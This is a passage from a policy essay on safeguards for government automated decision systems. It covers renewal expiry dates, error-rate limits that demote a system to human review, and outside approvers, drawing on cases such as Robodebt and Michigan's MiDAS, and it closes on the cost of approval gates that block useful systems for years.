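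To prevent this, an office can treat changes in staffing, time per file and screen design as changes to the system. M-25-21 offers a basis for this, because its definition of a "significant modification" includes changes to the conditions in which an agency uses AI. For example, if the time spent on each file fell by a quarter, the licensing office could have to plant test errors again before continuing. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests a broader test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This would be easier to apply than "principal basis", but it would also cover many harmless tools, which would need lighter safeguards.

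### Making a gate harder to bypass

An outside approver has less to gain from expansion than the team running the system, but loses that advantage if it answers to leaders judged on speed, as in the Emirates. Independence also isn't enough, because the Ombudsman in the Robodebt case was independent and still reached the wrong conclusion about the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations, stronger powers to obtain information, and a rule that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether new legislation is needed. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. An approver with these powers could ask to see the original legal advice and a random set of files instead of relying on a department's summary.

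*Published thresholds* make it harder to change the standard after a bad result. If Australia had announced that it would stop unless 80% of people responded to the pilot letters, everyone could have seen that the actual response rate of 40% was a failure. But a threshold can't detect a fault that nobody thought to measure, and an office can miss a threshold and carry on. Robodebt missed its recovery target by a wide margin and continued for three more years.

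*Automatic demotion* takes away a system's authority to act when its error rate passes a set limit. Michigan could have programmed MiDAS to stop issuing fraud findings and send the cases to staff if more than one in 20 rechecked findings was wrong. The first recheck would have triggered that change. M-25-21 comes close to this by ordering agencies to discontinue systems that don't comply, but each agency has to carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security took three months just to update its public record.

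*Expiry dates* work even if nobody is checking, because permission to act alone ends on a fixed day unless someone presents new evidence and signs a renewal. A six-month limit on pilots would have prevented Immigration and Customs Enforcement from calling its licence plate tool a pilot ten months after it went into operation. Expiry is probably the best protection against gradual drift, because keeping the old arrangement requires a decision. Renewals could become a formality. Requiring a fresh sample of rechecked cases each time would help, since an old sample would not show how an office handles cases after becoming understaffed.

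For a large office, the useful combination that takes the least work is probably a yearly expiry date and an automatic limit on errors, plus an outside approver for systems that can take away money or a livelihood. If outsiders also had to approve every meeting scheduler, they would have less time to review systems that could do the kind of harm MiDAS did.

### Gates that never open

A gate can also fail by blocking a good system for years. Langevin describes a Department of Veterans Affairs programme that uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. The models could miss people or flag the wrong ones, so they need careful checks. But if they work, each month of delay means some veterans miss a call that might have helped.

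American officials complain that this kind of delay is common. OPM issued its hiring guidance partly because it thought agencies were "overly cautious" in treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and found a risk-averse culture. It also reports that nearly 60% of AI uses with a known status were still in a pilot or in preparation. Gates aren't necessarily the cause, because many of these uses are new and agencies also lack money and skilled staff. Still, a pilot with no end date can keep a good system from wider use, as well as keep a bad one running.

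An official who refuses to let a system act automatically usually faces less blame than one who allows it. Someone wrongly charged with a debt can complain to a newspaper, while someone who would have received a faster decision may never know they missed out. Over time, a cautious official could reject every system without having to defend the result.

The approver should therefore have a deadline too. The head of licensing might get 60 days to decide whether the system can renew simple licences alone, and would have to publish the reasons for any refusal and what evidence would reverse it. If the head missed the deadline, the request should go to a more senior official, because automatic approval would let a bad system through whenever the office was busiest. A refusal should expire after a year, so that the office has to test the current model before refusing again.
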